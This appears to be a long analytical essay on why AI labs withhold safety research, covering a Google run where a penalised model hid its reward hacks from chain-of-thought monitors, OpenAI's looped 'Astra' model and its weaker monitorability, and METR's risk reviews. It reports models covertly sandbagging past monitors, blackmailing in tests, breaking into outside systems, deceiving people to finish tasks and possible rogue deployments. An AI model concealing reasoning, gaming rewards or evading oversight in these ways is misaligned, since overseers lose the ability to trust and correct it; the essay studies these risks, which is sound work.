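| An unsolved problem looks bad | Evidence that the problem exists |

A reader of the essay objected to the idea that customers will pay more for safer AI. A catastrophe caused by AI would harm everybody, so a single customer has little reason to pay extra for a supplier that makes one slightly less likely. On this view, a lab gains by keeping a safety technique secret only if the technique also prevents everyday failures. The MATS researcher replied that the two kinds of failure are hard to separate. For example, a model that uses computing power for unauthorised tasks costs its owner money, and the same behaviour may be an early sign of something much worse. The reply is convincing for cheating in particular, since a programmer doesn't want to pay for code that only appears to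 work. Unfortunately, it also means that labs have the strongest commercial reason to keep secret some of the techniques that other labs most need.

Unpublished safety research can also have more innocent explanations. A good paper takes a lot of work, and labs under pressure to release the next model may want their researchers to apply a result before writing about it. Much safety work consists of small engineering improvements that researchers wouldn't normally submit to a journal. Some results are too preliminary to publish without causing a false alarm. The MATS researcher thinks reasons like these probably account for most unpublished safety research.

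A shortage of time would delay flattering and unflattering papers about equally, but Adler, the former policy researcher and the former DeepMind staff all describe resistance that depended on what a paper said. Their accounts are therefore better evidence of hoarding than the number of unpublished papers. They come from only a handful of people, though, and a manager who sends back a paper because it offers no solution may sincerely think it unfinished. The MATS researcher suggests comparing how often labs publish safety papers and other papers over time, which could show a decline but not the reason for it. An auditor who saw the unpublished research under a confidentiality agreement, another of the essay's suggestions, would be better placed to judge the reason.

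In 2025, Sandhaus and colleagues asked people in a neighbouring industry, self-driving cars, why companies rarely share crash data. The MATS researcher reports that interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and one called the data "the new gold". Some also feared that the way a company stores and labels its data would reveal how it designs its models. The competitive motive to keep safety knowledge secret is probably weaker at AI labs, because a self-driving car company has to demonstrate safety before it can put its cars on the road, while a lab can usually sell a chatbot without doing so.

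Candour can also damage a lab's reputation. After Anthropic reported that Claude had blackmailed people in tests and had sometimes contacted the authorities about a user's apparent crimes, a reader of the essay complained that the press vilified the one company that published such research. The system card for Claude 4 listed contacting the authorities among "concerning extremes", but another reader thought Anthropic had presented it as a feature. Communications staff at other labs could easily conclude from the coverage that it is safer to say nothing.

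### Safety findings that help capabilities

Some safety research may deserve to stay private because it also makes models more capable. Interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, is the usual example. Researchers who can see which parts of a model are useful may also notice which parts waste computation, and another lab could use that to build a cheaper or stronger model. A LessWrong commenter defended Anthropic's caution by saying that somebody had already used its published interpretability work to improve capabilities. The commenter didn't name a paper, so the claim is hard to check.

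In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the lab trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers intended the technique to make models follow human wishes, but it also turned language models into useful chatbots, whose revenue funded more capabilities research. People still disagree about whether its overall effect on safety was good. Methods for supervising a model on tasks that people can't easily check raise the same problem, because better supervision also improves training.

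Papers of this kind are hard cases for the cost-benefit test, and the case for withholding them depends partly on what the lab itself does with the finding. If a lab withholds an interpretability result because it would speed up AI, but then uses the result to speed up work on its own models, it prevents only part of the acceleration, because secrecy slows only its competitors. The argument for secrecy is more persuasive if the lab also refrains from using the result, or if there is good reason to think the lab is more careful than its competitors.

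Labs could also share findings with one another privately. They founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to use it to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capabilities. *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that the public description of the agreement doesn't seem to cover remedies, such as techniques for keeping a model under control. Private exchange would spare a lab bad publicity and keep details from criminals. But it would do little to stop a finding from accelerating AI development, because the companies receiving it are the ones best able to use it to build a stronger model.

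Besides competition and the danger of helping attackers, labs have a narrower reason to withhold some research. Papers about misbehaving AI could make future models, which will learn from text on the internet, more likely to misbehave. The researcher Alex Turner calls this "self-fulfilling misalignment", but he does not want people to stop voicing their worries about AI.

### An accident in Google's training

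Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon contains a finding that is useful to others and that the company lost little by disclosing. The finding concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Models sometimes find a shortcut that scores well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a program might write one that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers.

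Labs try to discourage this with penalties. In one training run Google accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's written chain of thought. The model could now avoid the penalty either by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's report:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of words related to hacking | Down 61% |
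| Signs of hacking in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first figure would be misleading on its own, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that this number rose by 26% to 126, in line with the signs in its solutions. The shortcuts it did not mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half, although it had risen by about a quarter.

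Google also looked at a comparable run from after it had hidden the model's thoughts. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. So the penalty, rather than training alone, probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the penalized run.

Competitors learned very little from this that they could use against Google. They cannot build Gemini from it, and the general effect was already public from OpenAI's 2025 research, in which models hid their intentions after heavy training against a monitor that read their reasoning. The lesson for other labs is to check that no grader can see the chain of thought, and Google has good reason to want them to do so. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the accident to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and the full report urges the rest of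 the industry to keep reasoning transparent. Deciding whether to publish is harder when the safety-relevant fact is the secret method itself, as with the architecture of OpenAI's Astra.

Safety researchers learned more, because OpenAI had produced the effect on purpose, while Google showed that it can also happen by mistake and estimated its size. Outsiders can now ask any lab whether its graders ever see the chain of thought, which the lab can answer without describing its training recipe. The figures also show that reading the reasoning was still worthwhile after the damage, since the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks. The true share may be lower, because Google had to identify the unmentioned hacks from the solutions and would have missed any that left no trace there.

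In the passage that Cheng quotes, Google calls the run small and says that it was not part of any production model. The passage does not give the model's size, the strength of the penalty or the kind of tasks, so researchers cannot work out how much exposure to the penalty leads a model to leave things out of its reasoning, or whether a larger model would leave out more. Cheng notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so results from one company's models may not apply to another's. Google would probably lose little by publishing the strength of the penalty. It has a better reason to withhold the tasks and graders, which are a valuable part of a training recipe.

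Mowshowitz had similar complaints about the rest of Google's documentation. In his review, *Gemini 4 Argon*, he welcomed the report's length but often couldn't tell what its scores meant. Google lists the types of safeguard it uses, such as automated filters and monitors that read the chain of thought, and Mowshowitz attributes the lack of further detail to trade secrets. Some of that vagueness may also hinder attackers. Google's statement that Argon's results in tests by simulated attackers "satisfied required launch thresholds" is harder to defend, because readers can't check it without knowing the thresholds.

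The accident was also easy to admit because no customer had used the model. Google was slower to disclose a more embarrassing matter that year. In late July 2026 the testing company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into outside systems during its tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the four companies told the public separately over the following seven weeks, and that Google went last. Irregular regarded the breaches as a single issue, so a secret training method seems unlikely to explain the difference in timing. Google may have needed longer to investigate or to warn the organisations affected, or it may have been reluctant to publish bad news.

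## OpenAI's Astra: a secret method that bears on safety

In September 2026 OpenAI had to decide what to disclose about a secret method that may affect how well people can oversee GPT-6 Astra. Astra was the most capable model OpenAI had widely released up to then.

On 1 September, two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but would make Astra and similar models reveal less of their thinking. The article relied on an unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development. It called the technique recurrent depth. Researchers also call a model that uses it a looped transformer.

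### How a looped transformer works

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose a token, an ordinary transformer converts the text so far into long lists of numbers and sends them through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the numbers using its own weights and passes the result to the next. The output of the last layer determines the token. The model then adds this token to the text and starts again from the first layer.

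A looped transformer sends the numbers through some of its layers more than once before it chooses the token. Take a model with 32 layers that loops twice:

1. The numbers pass through layers 1 to 32 as usual.
2. Instead of choosing a token, the model feeds the output of layer 32 back into layer 1.
3. The numbers pass through the same 32 layers again, with the same weights.
4. The model uses this second output to choose the token.

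The numbers have gone through the equivalent of 64 layers, one after another, but the model has only 32 layers of weights.

In many designs only part of the stack loops. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, reports that this is true of Astra. If a model has a layers before the looped block, b layers in the block and c layers after it, and runs the block r times, each token passes through

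D = a + r × b + c

layers. In 2025 Geiping and colleagues published a small research model, Huginn, with a = 2, b = 4 and c = 2. At 32 loops, its eight layers of weights do the work of 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132 layers. The Information compared OpenAI's approach to this one.

Looping is attractive because it reduces the need for expensive memory to hold weights. If each layer in the first example held 10 billion weights at two bytes each, a 64-layer model would need 1,280 gigabytes for its layers, while the looped model would need 640. Both would do the same amount of arithmetic per token, so the saving comes from storing and moving fewer weights.

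Estimates of the total benefit vary a lot. Kahn mentions studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay posted on LessWrong the day after the news, is less favorable, noting that for years researchers found extra computation helped more when it went into more weights than into more loops. The makers of Loopie, a looped model from July 2026, believe they have overcome this, and one reader of the essay estimated its speed advantage at about 30%. Even that would be very valuable to a frontier lab. The change also resembles the secrets Amodei described as fitting in a few lines of code, since a programmer mainly has to run existing layers again, although getting such a model to train reliably is harder.

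### Serial depth and readable reasoning

Serial depth is the number of operations a model performs between writing one token and the next, counting only those in a chain where each uses the result of the one before. It differs from the total amount of arithmetic because a chip can do much of the arithmetic in parallel, and operations done in parallel don't lengthen the chain.

Some researchers count serial depth in layers, while others count single operations, and each layer contains several operations. Fabien Roger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, estimates that GPT-3, which has 96 layers, performs about 400 operations in series for each token.

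A model can get around this limit by writing an intermediate result into its chain of thought, reading it back and continuing from there. If a problem takes 6,400 layers of work in sequence, a model with a depth of 64 has to spread the work over at least 100 tokens, while a model with a depth of 128 needs only 50. A model with a depth of 6,400 could write the answer straight away, leaving no written reasoning for a person to check. Real models don't divide their work this neatly, but greater depth does reduce how much they need to write.

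Researchers call reasoning that stays in lists of numbers "neuralese". Every language model does some of it within each pass through its layers. A looped transformer can do more, and its makers can increase the amount by raising r. The design reported for Astra is still far from the most opaque possible. In some other designs, a model carries a private memory of numbers from each token to the next, so its hidden reasoning can grow without limit over a long task. According to the LessWrong essay, a looped transformer passes nothing more between tokens than an ordinary transformer does.

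### The alarm

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that the reported design "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, thought that if the news was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. No law or formal agreement set such a line. The closest thing to one was the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which described reading chains of thought as a promising but imperfect safety method. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the paper.

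An attack in July had given researchers a reason to value readable reasoning. OpenAI models had attacked the company Hugging Face on their own, and Kahn reports that investigators could hardly have reconstructed what happened without the models' chains of thought.

Many of the experts were more worried about Astra's successors than about Astra. Several told Kahn that OpenAI's example would normalize the technique and that other companies would take it further. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, pointed out that OpenAI itself could massively increase the recurrence. In the passages of The Information's article quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the limitation "isn't necessarily a significant issue with Astra", and the concern is about developers who adopt the technique and strengthen it. The article also mentioned that OpenAI was limiting its use of looping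 to keep the chain of thought legible.

### Pachocki's reply

About four hours after the story appeared, Pachocki responded on X. He feared that confused reporting would set off "a race into unmonitorability". He said the computation graphs of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, had a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". A computation graph maps which operations depend on which others, and its serial depth is the length of the longest chain. Pachocki added that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting weaker, for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture.

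He neither confirmed nor denied that Astra uses loops. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that when Hashim asked OpenAI for more detail, the company referred him back to the post.

Some people changed their minds as soon as they saw the number. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project had called the report "very bad if true". After reading Pachocki's post, he wrote that this was great news because the increase in hidden depth seemed to be minor. He still thought it very important that companies go no further in this direction until they have much better alignment tools.

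OpenAI disclosed a bound on Astra's depth but kept the method secret, and the bound alone gives competitors little help. If GPT-4 had 120 layers (a hypothetical figure), Astra's depth would be between 60 and 240. OpenAI could reach 240 with 240 ordinary layers, 120 layers run twice, 60 run four times or 8 run 30 times. A competitor who knows only the bound cannot tell which of these designs OpenAI used, and learns nothing about how to train any of them.

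The bound let the public rule out the worst interpretation of the news, because a model no more than twice as deep as one from 2023 still has to write down most of its reasoning on a hard problem. It also made looping seem less unusual, since labs had made models deeper before by adding layers and few people had objected. The LessWrong essay argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model, and may be slightly easier, because repeating the same weights restricts what the second pass can do.

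But outsiders cannot turn the bound of "a factor of two" into a number of layers, because OpenAI never published GPT-4's architecture. The essay's guess that Astra loops three or four times depends on an assumption about how deep the model would be without loops. Pachocki also did not explain whether his figure was an average or a maximum, which matters if Astra can loop more often on some tokens than on others.

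It is also unclear how much safety a limit on depth provides. Roger once proposed that a model still reasons mainly in text if it never performs more than 100,000 serial operations without passing through readable words. By that standard Astra is probably very safe, since a model four times as deep as GPT-3 would perform about 1,600. But the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving considers such generous limits close to useless. He had been asking specialists in circuit complexity, the branch of mathematics that studies what a computation of limited depth can achieve. So far they agreed that a limit guarantees little unless it is very low, and that a depth in the hundreds is already too much. If Irving is right, people need to test what a model can do within its depth.

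### The system card

OpenAI published such tests two days later. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI's launch summary listed this among the seven most important things to know about Astra's safety.

OpenAI had a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what Astra had done. The monitor saw only Astra's chain of thought, only its actions, or both. With only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains that left out the evidence or, in some cases, wrote almost nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned at greater length. The monitor did better on Astra than on Sol when it saw only actions, but generally did worse on Astra when it saw both.

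Other tests measured abilities that could weaken monitoring in future. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran some of them:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys instructions about the form of its chain of thought (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The same ability in AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

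The first two rows concern controllability, the model's ability to shape its reasoning on request. A tester might, for example, ask it to reason only in lower-case letters. That instruction is harmless, but a model that can follow it might also be able to keep something out of its reasoning. OpenAI's figures are for reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens. The third row is a time horizon. Without writing anything down first, Astra solves about half of the competition problems that take a person half an hour. AISI warned that this figure may be too high because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

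OpenAI also told Astra to do badly on a test and hide it. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes on a set of multiple-choice questions, but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra covertly underperforming without being told to. However, monitors that saw both reasoning and actions caught almost all sabotage attempts in several tests, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

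OpenAI released the model anyway, chiefly because it judged Astra to be better behaved. In a simulation of 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, the company's monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. Mowshowitz objects that some of OpenAI's evidence for good behaviour comes from reading Astra's chain of thought, which had just become less reliable. This objection applies less to the coding simulation, where a monitor can see most of the actions directly. But Astra remarked that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so it may behave differently outside the simulation.

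OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed a finding more worrying than the leak, with dozens of pages of supporting detail, while keeping its method secret.

### Did the architecture contribute?

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was "quite confident" that the changes in controllability were not due to architectural changes. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the question, went further on X and attributed the whole drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence. Neither OpenAI nor Korbak gave the evidence for ruling out the architecture.

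Even with this bound, the published figures allow greater depth to explain the entire jump. Pachocki applied the bound to OpenAI's frontier models in general, which presumably included Sol. Astra could therefore be four times as deep as Sol, if Sol had half of GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice. The LessWrong essay cites experiments on open models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the time horizon for tasks done without written reasoning. At that rate, a model would need only about 2.3 times Sol's depth to get from 3.6 minutes to 30.9.

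That is an upper limit on the possible effect of depth, and the true effect is probably smaller. The essay describes the experiments as imprecise, looping the same layers should help less than adding new ones, and a better-trained model can do more with the same depth. Still, OpenAI found that controllability rose along with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. More depth is an obvious way to increase that ability, so looping could have affected controllability indirectly.

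Mowshowitz suspects that something besides general intelligence contributed. He would have expected Astra's time horizon to be between five and nine minutes. This is one blogger's extrapolation, but OpenAI's own research partly supports it. In March, OpenAI had found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. Mowshowitz notes that further reinforcement learning had reduced this control in earlier models but increased it in Astra. OpenAI was still investigating the reason when it released the model. Possible causes other than looping include changes in the training data and accidental pressure on the chain of thought. Mowshowitz says such accidental pressure has happened at Anthropic.

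OpenAI could give better evidence without describing its method. It could train two small models that differ only in whether they loop, run its monitorability tests on both, and publish the difference in scores. Competitors would learn how much looping interferes with oversight, but not how to make looping work in a large model. The result might not carry over to a model of Astra's size, but it would be more useful than a statement of confidence.

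### What OpenAI has published since

According to Kahn, Pachocki said that OpenAI would share more about Astra's architecture, but Pachocki did not clearly promise this in his post. He said he would soon write about why monitoring was getting weaker, and he did so on 6 September.

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives three reasons. Labs have to supervise the messages that models send to people and other AI systems, and models now mix those messages with their reasoning, so it is harder to keep the reasoning free from supervision. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, better pretraining makes them much smarter even when they write nothing down. The essay doesn't give a loop count or describe Astra's design. The system card's chapter on training is just as general. It mentions diverse datasets, filtering and reinforcement learning,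 and OpenAI could have written much the same about its earlier reasoning models.

Pachocki also writes that OpenAI has hidden the chain of thought from users since o1 mainly to protect it from pressure to look presentable, which might have taught models to leave things out. He gives preventing distillation as a secondary reason. If so, withholding the chain of thought from the public helped safety as well as business. But outsiders see summaries instead, and AISI found that up to 80% of these were missing during long simulated cyberattacks.

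OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, describes a new version of Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer output tokens, at prices 20% lower per token. More computation per token could explain this pattern, but so could better training.

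OpenAI does not appear to have published a depth figure for GPT-6.2 Astra. Pachocki's bound covered the "present frontier models" of early September, so it does not apply to a model released eleven weeks later. An updated figure would let outsiders see whether OpenAI has increased the depth and would reveal as little about the method as the first one did.

### Greenblatt's three questions

Greenblatt welcomed Pachocki's openness about depth, but he noted that Astra might have a "dial" that OpenAI had set low for now. He asked three questions.

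**Could OpenAI easily run Astra at a much greater depth?** Greenblatt counted an increase as easy if it would take only a small amount of further training. Published research shows that the answer depends on the design. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn could make use of up to 64 loops, although they had rarely trained it with so many. Other researchers found that performance became unpredictable beyond the number of loops used in training.

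Competitors would learn more from a "yes" than from a "no". A "yes" would confirm that a frontier model keeps improving as its loops increase, which would be very useful to a lab deciding whether to try the technique. They would learn little from a "no" except that one approach has a ceiling. But if OpenAI refused to answer only when the truth was "yes", everyone could work out what a refusal meant. A company that wants to keep a "yes" secret therefore has a reason to stay silent in both cases.

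OpenAI could avoid this problem by promising not to use any model above a stated depth, internally or externally, without announcing it first. This would address much of Greenblatt's worry whether or not the dial exists, and competitors would learn nothing about how the model performs at higher settings.

**Is Astra's ability to reason out of sight a large jump, or one above the earlier trend?** Answering this question takes test results and does not reveal any method. OpenAI and AISI had largely answered it by 3 September. Controllability nearly quadrupled in OpenAI's test, and the time horizon rose more than eightfold, if contamination did not inflate it. Outsiders can't easily check the time horizon figure because OpenAI does not offer customers a version of Astra with its reasoning switched off.

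**Does the design make it natural to add far more depth in future?** A full answer to this question would reveal more than an answer to either of the other two, because it would describe how well OpenAI's technique scales. Academic results are mixed. The LessWrong essay includes a survey of them, but its writer had Anthropic's model Claude Fable compile it and did not check most of it. According to that survey, Huginn's average of 32 loops, at 3.5 billion weights, is still the record for a model of any size. A later model, Ouro, used four loops, and Loopie, the largest at 20 billion weights, uses two. In one set of experiments, simple looped models got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine.

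So a few loops may be the most efficient number, in which case the technique would pose little danger to monitoring. Nobody outside the labs knows whether the same holds at Astra's scale. The essay's writer sees no reason to worry more about a looped model than about an ordinary one of the same depth, but is more worried about looped models overall because their depth is easier to increase. Making an ordinary model deeper means running the extra layers throughout training, while a looped model can do most of its training at a low loop count and run at a higher one later.

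OpenAI has a good reason not to publish its scaling results, but here too it could state a limit instead. In the system card, it promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it did not say what the limit was. When monitoring weakened again in some tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, outsiders could not tell whether the model had moved closer to the limit or passed it. The limit would consist of scores on tests that OpenAI has already described publicly, so trade secrecy is a weak reason for withholding it.

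### Published research and the fear of a race

One defence of OpenAI is that it was hiding very little. Researchers described transformers that reuse their layers as early as 2018, and university researchers have studied looped versions steadily since 2023. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish news item that relays a TechCrunch story, cites The Information as reporting that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also discussed the technique.

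In the cost-benefit test, k was close to 1 for the idea of looping. It was much lower for two other facts: that a leading lab had found looping worthwhile in its best model, and how the lab had trained that model. The leak made the first of these widely known. After 1 September OpenAI could still protect the training details, but it gained less by refusing to confirm that Astra loops. Confirmation would still have helped competitors somewhat, because they had only an anonymous source.

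Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to the reporting and declined to confirm or deny it. He argued that revealing technical methods speeds up the spread of frontier capabilities, and that only an extraordinary public interest could justify it. This is a serious argument against publishing a training recipe, but it hardly applies to Pachocki's bound, which contained no technique. OpenAI gave the bound only after the leak, so nothing in this case suggests that the company would have volunteered it otherwise.

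Pachocki and his colleagues worried instead that partial information could be worse than none. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wrote that a race to the bottom caused by "a false belief that OpenAI is using neuralese models would be incredibly stupid". A competitor who thinks OpenAI has given up readable reasoning may see less point in preserving it in its own models. Some of the coverage could give readers that false belief. Kahn, for example, ended an explanation of looped transformers by stating that the final answer is the model's only output in natural language, although Astra writes a chain of thought that both OpenAI and AISI have read.

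The danger was real, but it was a better reason to publish the bound early than to stay silent. The false belief spread while nobody outside OpenAI had a correct figure, and it lost much of its support within hours of Pachocki's post. If OpenAI had stated the depth when it first announced Astra, the leak would have caused less confusion.

Accurate information could also start a race. If a little looping makes a model cheaper, a competitor may try much more of it. Mowshowitz doubts that labs will stay at a low depth for long if a greater depth works better. Carroll was more hopeful, since nobody wants extremely capable models that can do severe harm undetected, and he called on labs to agree on bounds for monitorability. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to help set an industry standard with precise technical specifications. For serial depth, such a standard would require each lab to publish a figure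 like Pachocki's, measured in the same way, but not to reveal how it reached that figure.

The figure would also have to be true, and so far the public has only Pachocki's word for it. The policy analyst Dean Ball complained that people were settling technical questions on social media with almost no facts. He compared this to arguing about a listed company's finances without audited accounts. He wanted independent experts to examine the architecture of OpenAI's models and report their views to the government and the public.

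## METR's risk reviews and the labs' right to redact

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was already doing part of the work that Ball asked for. Labs let its staff test unreleased models and read internal documents, and METR publishes its own judgement of the risk. In return, a lab can usually redact passages from the report before anyone else sees it.

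Under these terms, an evaluator can read a lab's secrets and take them into account without disclosing them, but the lab still decides how much of the evidence the public sees.

### The Frontier Risk Report

On 19 May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, about the danger that AI agents intentionally cause harm inside the companies that build them. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, for example by writing and running code. The report covers February and March 2026, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's copy of METR's announcement, METR tested internal models, read their chains of thought and reviewed non-public evidence about how well the companies could control their agents.

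METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its findings under means, motive and opportunity. Agents could complete some software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, they rebuilt complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the source code. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but a capable opponent could disable or fool them.

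METR's main conclusion concerned "rogue deployments", in which agents operate without people knowing about it or having allowed it. METR found it plausible that the companies' agents could have started a very small one, and that they might have had a reason to. METR judged that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a priority. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

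Outsiders could hardly have reached this conclusion from system cards, which each describe one model at release. The danger METR studied arises while a company uses its best models internally, sometimes before the public has heard of them. METR also says its access let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

### Questions that needed a reason

Much of the non-public information came from a written questionnaire. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped to run the project, describes the process in *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026). Together with METR's announcement, her account gives these steps:

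1. METR planned the argument it wanted to make about risk and wrote questions to fill in its parts.
2. Each question needed a clear link to misalignment risk that a company would see at a glance.
3. METR's contact at each company passed the answers up the hierarchy, lawyers and communications staff looked at them, and the company sent an official response.
4. METR wrote a private report for each company.
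5. Each company approved which of its non-public evidence METR could publish, but had no editorial control over the public report.

METR also had rules for anonymising information. Its summary, for instance, describes the companies' monitoring as variable in quality but does not rank the companies. Anonymity probably makes a company more willing to admit a weakness. But it also keeps customers from knowing which companies' monitoring is poor, and it leaves the company with the worst system under little pressure to improve it.

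Having to justify every question also kept METR from making open requests, such as "describe your training process in detail". It could ask about dangers it already suspected, but Cotra complains that it had no room to discover dangers nobody had thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without its blueprints, by asking the owner whether he knows of any doors that might be unlocked.

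The companies had a reason to insist on the rule, since a full answer to that open request would amount to a training recipe, and an evaluator holding four competitors' recipes would be an attractive target for spies. But the rule assumes that someone outside the lab can tell in advance which facts matter for safety. METR's evidence included statements that the companies had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Such a statement can be true even if a company did so by accident, as Google did in the run it later described. Cotra notes that several companies have reported such accidents. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has a section on the subject, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists under a heading about exposing the chain of thought to grading pressure "quite a lot". An engineer who had described the whole training process to METR might have mentioned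 such an accident without knowing that it mattered.

For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss everything the companies had supplied. Cotra writes that many new considerations came up once the redactions were settled and the group could talk to more people. One METR employee who tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company had to avoid giving anything away in meetings with his own manager for three weeks.

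METR described its system for handling confidential information in a February 2026 post. The system has six levels of secrecy and uses animal codenames, such as "playful-panda", for unreleased models. Staff practise answering awkward questions and learn that even confirming that they lack access to something can give information away. METR also tells them not to comment on labs on the basis of non-public information. Labs would probably share much less without such rules. But the rules also mean that fewer people look for mistakes in the evaluator's reasoning, which is the same drawback that secrecy has inside a lab.

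### What the companies said about hidden reasoning

METR's list of suspected dangers included neuralese, the unwritten reasoning that later alarmed people about Astra. Cotra describes the question as whether models had architectures that let them think in neuralese "instead of English". All four companies said they did not use such architectures.

Nothing published shows that OpenAI's answer was wrong, though it may look wrong given the news about Astra four months later. The report covers February and March, and OpenAI released Astra in September. No public source establishes whether OpenAI's best internal model in the spring looped any of its layers.

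METR's claim is also narrower than Cotra's. In its summary, METR wrote that each company's most capable model could not carry out "long chains of serial reasoning without its chain of thought". A model that loops a few times may still fit this description, as long as it stays within the bound that Pachocki later gave for OpenAI's frontier models. OpenAI could therefore have used a little looping in the spring and still answered METR's question truthfully.

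Asking how much a model can compute per token would have been more useful than asking whether it can reason at length without writing. Suppose one model passes each token through 60 layers and another through 240. Neither can reason at length without writing, so both companies would give METR the same answer, although the second model can do four times as many sequential steps per token. If METR had asked for this serial depth and published a range, readers could have compared it with Pachocki's figure in September to see whether depth had changed.

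In addition to using the companies' own statements, METR measured how well their models did on four benchmarks without written reasoning, much as AISI later tested Astra. This kind of test works regardless of what a company has said about its model's architecture. However, it can miss abilities that the chosen tasks don't require, and the results apply only to the models METR tested.

### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

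METR's second review examined Anthropic's report on its own risks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published this Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. The report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. METR read the internal version rather than the redacted one released to the public.

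Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is close to a safety case. It defends the rating with a series of claims, three of which are especially important. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed. It considers it very unlikely that a model is severely and pervasively misaligned without the company knowing. It also expects safeguards such as monitoring to stop most of the harm that a misaligned model might attempt, though it calls this only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is both pervasive and unknown.

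A simplified formula makes it easier to see how such an argument depends on its parts:

risk = P(able) × P(willing) × P(not stopped)

The risk is the chance that a model is capable of catastrophic harm, multiplied by the chance that a capable model would attempt it and the chance that safeguards would then fail. As an illustration, if each chance is 1 in 10, the risk is 1 in 1,000. A reader who accepts only the first figure, and thinks each of the others could be as high as 1 in 2, gets a risk as high as 1 in 40.

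In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess matched Anthropic's rating. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, the first factor in the formula, and gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

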